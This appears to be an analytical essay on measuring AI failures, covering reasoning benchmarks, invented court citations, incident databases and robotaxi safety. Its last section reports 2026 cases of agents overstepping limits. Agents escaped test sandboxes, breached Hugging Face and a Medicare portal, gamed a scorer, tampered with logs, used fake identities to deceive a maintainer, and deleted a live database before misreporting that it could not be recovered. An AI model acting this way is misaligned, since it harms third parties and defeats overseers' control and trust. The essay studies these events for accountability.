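A larger study, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), looked for the same weakness in other everyday tasks. It introduced SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that can't work but include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. In one, a user wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips to make and what they will cost. To pass, a model has to point out that the sand would run out of the bottom instead of planning the trips.

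Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the problem but still complied with the request in 44% of cases.

These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues tested draft questions on strong models and kept the ones that produced failures. If a model spotted the problem too easily, they had the question rewritten to hide it better. They say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses, so a low score is somewhat like a large folder of screenshots of wrong answers. The selection may also have lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the most, because both were among the models used to find difficult questions.

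The researchers argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but that the way a task is presented suppresses it. To test this, they took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only whether the underlying fact was true. The models then passed at least 90% of the time.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the test included only cases in which the models had already shown some awareness of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the problem but complied anyway on 13.2% of all the questions, and never mentioned it on 41.1%. The recovery test therefore covered only about a quarter of its failures, and the results can't be extended to the rest.

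Better evidence comes from a test on all 1,145 questions, in which the researchers told two models to check first whether the tools and conditions would allow the task. GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The share of cases in which DeepSeek failed to mention the problem fell from 43% to 5%. The models do seem to have already had much of the knowledge they needed. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would also score very well.

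### Reversing the right answer

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect a model that objects to everything. A model might recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two, because the user doesn't need the car there and can walk.

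They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a very small edit reverses the right answer, such as changing a couch to a lamp in a question about carrying it. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which people largely agreed. The measure they care about, *selectivity*, is

S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the more cautious action when the hidden requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses the same action after the edit removes the requirement. S is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that ignores the requirement.

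| | Requirement applies, p(A) | Requirement removed, p(R) | Selectivity, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

An ordinary test would report only the first column, where Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score. The second column shows that it often took unnecessary precautions. The human figures probably overstate how well people did, because the researchers used the same people's answers to choose the questions.

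Questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. GPT-5.4 got only 47% of them right when the requirement applied. The average model chose driving 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Some models do better on similar questions than their answers to the viral one suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the viral question in all ten of Opper's runs and in all 20 of Jo's trials without added instructions, but it got 60% of the questions of this type right in a broader set by Li and colleagues. Questions spread online because they produce striking failures, so they tend to be harder for models than typical questions of the same kind.

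The paired questions also test prompt fixes more strictly. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts, including one that broke the goal into steps much as Jo's did, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Another prompt told models to imagine that the most obvious object or place was missing. With that prompt, DeepSeek R1 was about as accurate as before when the requirement applied, but it took the unnecessary precaution 31 percentage points more often when the requirement didn't apply.

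This doesn't overturn Jo's result. The four models were already right on most of the questions where the requirement applied, so they had less room to improve than Sonnet 4.5, which started from zero. But Jo never tested the gift-card version, so some of the improvement could have come from a general push towards recommending driving. That probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, given how Sonnet 4.5 described the task in its right answers.

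Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They calculated

s(d) = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers to walk a distance d. For a trip to a coffee shop, s should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should be negative at every distance. Instead, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models preferred walking to the car wash until it was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

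These six models don't fit neatly into either hypothesis from the earlier calculation. The need to bring the car did affect their answers, so the relevant knowledge wasn't wholly absent. But they weighed that need against the distance, when it should have settled the matter.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but it barely preferred walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. In Opper's test, the same model recommended driving in only one of ten runs. The two tests differed in several ways, including the wording and whether the model had to give a reason.

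### Which ChatGPT got it wrong?

A mathematics puzzle from the same month shows how much can depend on the version. On 22 February, Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) asked why a system said to solve competition problems had failed at this:

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320

Each letter stands for a digit, two letters may share a digit, and A can't be zero. The sum equals 10,000A + 2,000B + 300C + 40D + 5E, and seven sets of digits solve the puzzle. The blogger had found all seven by hand, but ChatGPT missed some.

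He had used the free version some time earlier, and thought it was probably GPT-5.1. His co-blogger Lance gave the problem to a paid version, which wrote a short program to try the possibilities and found all seven. It also solved the problem by logic when Lance asked. A commenter reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, also got it right. Lance, who had first heard about the failure in November, suggested not posting about what ChatGPT can't do "if you wait three months".

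The failure was real and mattered to anyone using the free version at the time. But like the "December" video, it was weak evidence about the best models. The later successes also don't show how much the underlying model had improved, because the paid version could run code. The puzzle had also been on LinkedIn for three months, so the answer may have been online.

A question becomes less useful as a test once it is famous, because models can draw on articles about it. In Opper's later polls, Sonar Pro answered a version of the car wash question correctly while citing articles about the car wash test. In another poll reported by Opper, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving and GPT-5.5 recommended walking. On a reworded version in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 4 models*, GPT-5.4 recommended walking, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended driving.

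GPT-5.5's mistake suggests that the problem persisted after the publicity, but it is only one answer. The right answers are harder to interpret, because a newer model may have learned about the question from the coverage. None of these polls or studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they can't show whether the best models of late November still make this kind of mistake.

### Telling a missing ability from an unreliable one

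A tester who wants to know why a model failed can vary the conditions and see what changes:

| Test | If the ability is missing | If the ability is present but unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question many times in new conversations and count every answer | Right answers are no more common than guessing would produce | Some answers are right, though perhaps very few |
| Ask the model to state the goal first, or let it reason for longer | Little improvement | Often a large improvement |
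| Make a small edit that reverses the right answer | The answer rarely changes | The answer changes more often than not |
| Ask about the necessary fact on its own | Wrong or inconsistent answers | Mostly right answers |
| Write new questions of the same kind and keep them offline | Failure on nearly all of them | Success that varies with the wording and details |

The first test may need many runs. If a model is right 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer. In the second test, the prompt mustn't contain the answer, and the tester should also try the prompt on the reversed question. For every test, the tester should record the model, version, settings and date.

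In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked unreliable rather than incapable. It failed the viral question all 30 times without help, but answered correctly 17 times out of 20 when it had to state the task. It also got most other questions of that type right, and usually changed its answer when a small edit removed the requirement.

Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, seems closer to lacking the ability. It was right on only 28% of the paired questions in which something had to be at the destination. When Li and colleagues told it to list the necessary conditions first, the share of hidden-requirement questions it got right in all ten runs fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. Stating the requirement outright helped Llama more than any other model. Llama could use the missing fact when it was given, but often failed to come up with it by itself.

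## Whether failures are becoming more common

Even if every new model did better on questions like the car wash one, people could still receive more wrong answers each year, because they ask more questions. In a made-up example, people ask chatbots a billion questions a week and 1% of the answers are wrong, which makes 10 million errors a week. If use doubles and the error rate halves, there are still 10 million errors a week. If use triples and the error rate halves, there are 15 million, and a newspaper could truthfully report that AI is making more mistakes than ever, even though its error rate has halved.

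Nobody sees all the errors, so a published count also depends on how many of them somebody records:

C = N × e × r

Here N is the number of uses, e is the share of uses that go wrong, and r is the share of those errors that someone notices, reports and writes down. N is the *denominator*, the number of uses, filings or miles that a count must be divided by to give a rate. A rise in the count C is evidence of a rise in e only if we know roughly how N and r changed.

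Invented court citations are the best test case for this because the decisions are public and dated, and researchers have measured e directly for some of the models involved.

### Two thousand decisions

Lawyers first took notice in June 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two of them for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since collected such decisions from around the world. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found 116 in his database in May 2025. By the end of that year it had 712, about 90% of them written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database listed 2,022 on 5 September 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States.

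Charlotin's entries are decisions in which a court discussed AI use in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and he doesn't claim to track all fake citations. An entry need not involve a penalty, and Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer recorded a professional sanction.

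The problem has persisted, although several people who followed it closely expected it to pass. Willison had hoped that publicity about the Manhattan case would "inoculate" lawyers against repeating it. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a list of UK cases, knew of only two or three in February 2025 and thought the technology would soon improve enough to make the problem insignificant. His list reached 100 entries in October 2026, and he writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) that he "was proved wrong".

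He was certainly wrong that the cases would fade, but that doesn't show he was wrong about the technology, because his 100 entries are a C and his expectation was about e. The list also includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI.

### Accelerating or levelling off

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the problem in US courts as accelerating, since Charlotin's database had 574 cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for all of 2025. Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) supports these figures. It gives almost the same number for 2025, taken from the database in late July, along with 11 cases for 2023, 37 for 2024 and 668 for 2026 up to then.

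Comparing half a year with the whole previous year doesn't show when the increase happened. The Note's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, an unsigned summary and so a weaker source, reports 25 cases for early 2025 and 249 for the last quarter of that year.

| Period | US cases | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (taken here as the first quarter) | 25 | 0.3 |
| October to December 2025 | 249 | 2.7 |
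| January to June 2026 | 574 | 3.2 |
| Added to the database, 27 July to 10 October 2026 | 252 | 3.4 |

The last row counts entries by the date they were added to the database, and some will concern earlier decisions, but the pattern is still fairly clear. Cases rose tenfold during 2025, then slowed: the quarterly average in the first half of 2026 was 287 cases, only 15% above the last quarter of 2025. Comparing yearly totals therefore shows the number doubling, even though the quarterly count has nearly levelled off.

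LawDistrict, which analysed the database for the article in Legal Reader, projected 1,200 to 1,300 US cases for 2026. Subtracting the earlier years from the October total leaves about 918 cases for 2026. At that rate, the year would end with roughly 1,180, just short of the projection, though late additions could still bring the count into the projected range.

Whether cases rose or fell between the first two quarters of 2026 is harder to establish. The Note reports that the first quarter nearly matched the previous quarter's 249 cases. If that is right, the second quarter must have had at least 325, about 30% more than the first. But UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, a separate count, found more than 225 cases in the first quarter in the federal courts alone. Federal cases make up about 68% of Charlotin's US entries, so 225 of them would suggest a US total of around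 330. The second quarter would then have had only about 245, roughly 25% fewer than the first. The second estimate seems more likely to me, but my only reason is that a summary written soon after a quarter ends will miss decisions that nobody has found yet.

Keckley (2026) reports in Law360 that a legal scholar's research found that the worldwide number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The second-quarter fall is better evidence of a decline, because the third quarter had ended less than four weeks before the article appeared, and the newest quarter nearly always looks low until cases found later are added. The very rapid growth therefore ended around the turn of the year. The number of cases has since stayed far above its 2024 level, but these figures don't show whether it is now slowly rising or falling.

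### Slow courts and sharper eyes

A decision often comes out months after the filing it discusses, and the filing comes after the chat that produced it. Decisions from early 2026 therefore mostly concern text from models of 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, can have contributed almost nothing to the totals so far.

Courts have also become better at noticing these failures. In May, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Westlaw, one of the two main US legal databases, has added a heading for AI misuse to its century-old index of legal topics.

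The same article shows how much the count depends on the source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. The librarian who wrote the article had set up a Westlaw alert for new cases, but it stopped working when Westlaw reworded its warning. To anyone relying on that alert alone, new cases would have appeared to stop.

Langham's figures on penalties are slight evidence that r has risen. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025 (19%), but in only 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9%). Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Langham reads the numbers as a continuing crackdown, even though a smaller share of cases led to a penalty. The mix of people hardly changed, with lawyers accounting for 40% of the cases in 2025 and 38% in 2026. Judges may now be writing about minor lapses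 that they would once have ignored, in which case some of the growth in cases comes from increased recording. Penalties may also come after the first decision, so the 2026 figures could still rise.

Automatically checking every court filing could push the count up much further, even with no change in the AI that people use. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI systems could find errors that the researchers had planted in legal briefs. Their best agent, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the faulty citations, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It was best at the crudest errors. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, reports that the agent caught every citation to a case that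 didn't exist. The agent also found more than ten citation typos in briefs that people had written before such tools existed.

The count could also fall because errors became harder to detect. LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors from the database and found that 53% were invented authorities, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A clerk can expose an invented case with a quick search, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the argument. If models invented fewer cases but misdescribed more real ones, courts would catch fewer errors even though the filings were no more reliable.

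### The models that litigants use

Liu and colleagues also measured how often models invent legal citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some time, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or the reference belonged to a case with another name. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations, the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%.

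The rate therefore fell by a factor of twenty and then rose by a factor of five. Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of the earlier models makes the reversal look as large as possible, but a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand, so the choice of comparison probably doesn't explain it. The requests imitated filings that courts had already caught, so the rates may be higher than for legal work in general. The experiment also covered only one company's free models and none of the frontier models of 2026.

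A judge cares whether a document contains any invented case. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors are independent, a document of that length has a 13% chance of containing at least one error when the error rate is 1.23%, and a 53% chance when it is 6.57%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which adds to the work of checking a filing and gives anyone who skips that work more chances to be caught.

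Many people in the database probably used models like these. About 60% of the US cases and 64% of Lee's British entries involve people without a lawyer. The Decoder describes Reddit guides for immigrants who want to sue the US government over stalled applications. One recommends Microsoft's Copilot because "it's free and comes with Windows computers". Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the lawyers practised alone or in small firms.

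The courts rarely establish which tool was responsible. Vaquill found a tool named in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries. About half of those were ChatGPT or another GPT model, but some were products sold to lawyers for legal research. Some people may not have chosen to consult an AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report on a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

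Worse models can't explain most of the rise in cases. US cases grew fourteenfold between 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.1 appeared too late in 2025 to have had much influence on that year's decisions. Most of the growth must have come from wider use and better detection, but nobody has a good measure of either. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of summer associates at law firms who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. That is only a fifth more users, in a group that seldom files anything alone, and the figures don't show how much each of them used AI.

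### What gets into an incident database

The task is harder for general databases, which are meant to cover every kind of AI harm. An *incident* is a harm or near-harm that such a database has recorded from a deployed AI system. Stanford HAI's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards, and its monthly totals have also been rising.

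An error becomes one of the 362 only if somebody notices it, suspects an AI system, and complains, and a journalist finds the complaint interesting. An editor of the database then has to find the story, accept it, and decide whether it is a new incident or another report of an old one. If the 10 million weekly errors in the opening illustration were real, a database that recorded 362 incidents a year would be catching about seven of them a week. A small change in what interests journalists could easily affect the number of recorded incidents more than a large change in the error rate.

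The filters also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A chatbot that gave slightly bad financial advice to a million people might never appear in them.

Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows that the number of entries can differ greatly from the number of harms. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, representing two harms, and twelve for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve were individual cases. The others were safety tests and composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.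 A single company disclosure can therefore change an estimate by thousands, and the 2024 figure may be low only because no company had published anything comparable.

Reporting delays also distort this trend. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, drawn from 565 press reports over more than ten years. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of the months had no incidents. With so few incidents, one month with an unusually high count can be mistaken for a trend.

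### Dividing by use

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately and then comparing how fast each has grown:

change in ln(rate) = change in ln(harm) − change in ln(exposure)

The paper calls a problem "escalating" if use and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling, even though total harm may still go up. It also allows the answer that the evidence is too poor to tell, which is sensible because estimates of exposure are often very rough.

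A crude calculation shows why. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users of ChatGPT in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Recorded incidents rose by 55%, from 233 to 362, while ChatGPT's users multiplied by 2.7, so incidents per user fell by about 40%. But many of the incidents involve deepfakes, cars or facial recognition, for which ChatGPT's users are the wrong denominator, and nobody knows how r changed. The calculation is enough to show that the rise in recorded incidents isn't evidence that AI became less safe to use, but it doesn't show that AI became safer.

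For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use an unusual denominator, the number of stars that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They halved the value of each star every two years. Stars measure interest among programmers, so they don't count fraudsters who pay for a ready-made service. The researchers conclude that statistical models of this kind are inadequate for judging risk and recommend that experts use them only as an aid.

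### News answers and robotaxis

Some organisations avoid the problem by deciding which answers to check before counting failures. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Because the 45% includes faults such as poor sourcing, quoting it as the share of false answers more than doubles the 20% figure for accuracy.

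An earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers. The drop from 51% to 45% isn't a reliable trend, because the second test added many more broadcasters and languages. The BBC's own results, which make a fairer comparison, improved somewhat. Both tests are too old to describe the assistants of late 2026. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has reported 39 major errors in AI answers, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the assistants were asked.

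Self-driving cars have the best usage data for calculating failure rates, because companies record every mile. California also requires them to report collisions, so the figures there don't depend on what the press chooses to cover. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rate of Waymo's robotaxis, over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, to estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

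Those miles run only to the end of January 2025, and Waymo had plenty of bad news afterwards. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them hit chains and gates, and in December it recalled 3,067 because some had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The second recall was two and a half times as large as the first mainly because Waymo had more cars. Every car runs much the same software, so a recall covers most or all of the fleet, and its size reflects the number of cars on the road more than the danger of the fault. The school-bus fault was still real, and a low overall crash rate does not excuse repeatedly breaking a rule meant to protect children.

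The comparison with human drivers has weaknesses. Waymo employs the researchers, although the data on its crashes are public. The company chooses where its cars drive, and during the study they carried passengers mainly on city streets rather than motorways. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car. Many minor crashes also go unreported, so the researchers had to estimate how many there were. That uncertainty matters less for serious crashes, which the police usually attend.

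The distance is also too short to say much about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so on average they would have less than one in 56.7 million. Waymo would need to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% sure that its rate was below the human one. Even that wouldn't show that its cars are getting safer, which would require comparing similar miles from one year to the next.

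### Sampling the filings nobody complained about

The share of court filings that contain invented citations is unknown. US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, and UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases of AI misuse that year, or about one for every 1,700 pending cases. But most of the 633,000 probably involved no AI, and the 367 include only those that a court caught and wrote about.

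Researchers could instead draw filings at random and check every citation. Many of the filings are on CourtListener, a free archive of US court records. The test by Liu and colleagues suggests that software can find nearly all the invented cases, with people reviewing its warnings. If 1% of filings by people without lawyers contained an invented case, a sample of about 4,700 filings a year would usually be enough to detect a fall to 0.5%. Judges' growing suspicion couldn't affect the result, because the researchers would choose the filings. The researchers could also sort the filings by submission date instead of waiting for a decision.

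This would still combine the model's errors with the filer's failure to check. Repeating the 92 requests on each new free model would measure the model's errors alone. On present evidence, that rate fell steeply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and was rising again by late 2025. AI companies could supply the denominator that outsiders lack by publishing how many legal documents people ask their models to draft each month and which models write them.

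## Failures that come from greater capability

When a model invents a court case, readers have reason to think it less capable. Some of the most alarming AI stories of 2026 are evidence of greater capability, because the system managed something hard that nobody had authorised. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July, a reasonable reader would have raised their estimate of what such agents can do and lowered their confidence that OpenAI could control them.

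In a *failure of ability*, a system can't do what someone asked. In a *failure of control*, it does something its operators neither asked for nor allowed. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such unsanctioned acts "genie behavior". The chance that one of them does harm depends on both ability and control:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

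Suppose an agent tries something unauthorised in one of every 1,000 runs and succeeds in one of every 20 attempts. If its successor tries equally often but succeeds half the time, harmful incidents per run rise tenfold, even though the new model is no less obedient. A weak model can also look well behaved just because its attempts fail and nobody notices them.

### Four cases from 2026

Most of the facts about these cases come from the organisations responsible for the models or the tests: a technical report by OpenAI, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For the Australian case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

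| Target | Date | Outcome | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 19 June | An OpenAI agent read non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records | OpenAI, in an email to the portal's operator on 10 September |
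| Three organisations that Anthropic hasn't named | From April | In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| People and projects on the open internet | 25–28 July | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with no known harm | AISI, by August |

The attack on Hugging Face began inside ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments, to contain them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less. According to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and 688 of them joined the attack.

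In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that he and two other outside investigators found that the agents had a general way to cheat on their test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the test's scorer accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), gave an incomplete account, describing the agents as hunting for the test's answers.

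Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence of capability, because the agents defeated controls that OpenAI had built to stop them and then broke into a technology company with its own defences. But they worked as a group, and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they pursued goals they couldn't have achieved individually. Even without teamwork, having more agents makes it more likely that one will succeed. If each of about 1,200 agents, roughly the number using the message board, had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. These agents could also share what they found. The incident is therefore weak evidence that a single agent could do the same thing reliably.

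**The Medicare breach** took much less skill. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry it was "not super-sophisticated". The breach is still strong evidence about control, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, the agent was looking up public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the normal route didn't give it the figures, it found and exploited a flaw in the portal.

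**The three breaches by Claude models** also took only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, they did have access, and they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned correctly that this would be a real attack if done on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that everything was staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Its serious misjudgement about where it was, a failure of ability, helped to cause a failure of control.

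In the worst sequence at AISI, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, which he refused to do. Because the attempt failed, it is weaker evidence of capability than the Hugging Face attack, but nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

AISI's headline figures should be compared with the number of runs for each model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are uncertain because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

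### The deleted database

An agent can also do serious damage without doing anything difficult. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X at the time, the agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he couldn't get the data back. He later recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

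Deleting a database takes no unusual skill, but the agent had the chance to do it only because it programmed well enough for Lemkin to let it work on a live system. Its judgement wasn't good enough for that access. Its false statement about recovery was an ordinary failure of ability, much like an invented citation. Replit's remedy limited the damage a bad decision could do, without relying on the agent to make better decisions.

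### How much was human error

People made serious mistakes in all four of the 2026 cases. Qubit reports that 30% to 40% of the tasks in OpenAI's test were faulty because they needed a file that was missing or a connection that was blocked. According to OpenAI's report, the trouble began in May, when an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the notes grew into a message board.

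On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents, but the staff on duty advised against stopping the test. On 4 July the agents' activity took a shared service offline. OpenAI investigated, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents got onto the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

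These mistakes gave the agents the opportunity, but they don't explain why the agents took it. Anthropic's incidents show this distinction more clearly than OpenAI's do. In all four runs that breached the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A newer research model, in a different scenario with the same kind of misconfiguration, also realised that its target was real, and it stopped. Anthropic cautiously takes this as a sign that newer models behave better, though it stresses that these weren't controlled comparisons, and one run of the newer model is very little evidence. But if the open connection had been the whole cause, recognising a real target wouldn't have led any of the models to stop.

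AISI's test supports the same conclusion. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable within the agent's limits. But in other runs, an agent exceeded its limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

Training makes it harder to divide the blame. Qubit writes that OpenAI had trained its models never to give up on a task and rewarded them only for finishing it. OpenAI's staff chose that method, so in one sense the cause is human again. But unlike a bad network setting, which affects only the site where someone made it, a trained habit of working around every obstacle stays with the model wherever it is used.

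### Tests with the safeguards off

In both AISI's and OpenAI's tests, staff had deliberately disabled filters that the public versions of the models have. AISI warns that it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. Its 10 runs out of 122 therefore don't show that 8% of ordinary sessions go wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found only six such cases, about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't describe ordinary use either.

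The missing safeguards were mainly filters against misuse. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, so the incidents show that this training wasn't enough by itself in these conditions. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards, but its assignment was the sort of research people ask chatbots to do every day.

Both companies maintain that their public products would have caught the behaviour, but outsiders have only partly checked this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its public safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Replit's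 agent, meanwhile, was a commercial product that a customer was using. Such failures are probably much rarer under ordinary conditions, but they can still happen.

### Whether the companies gain from these stories

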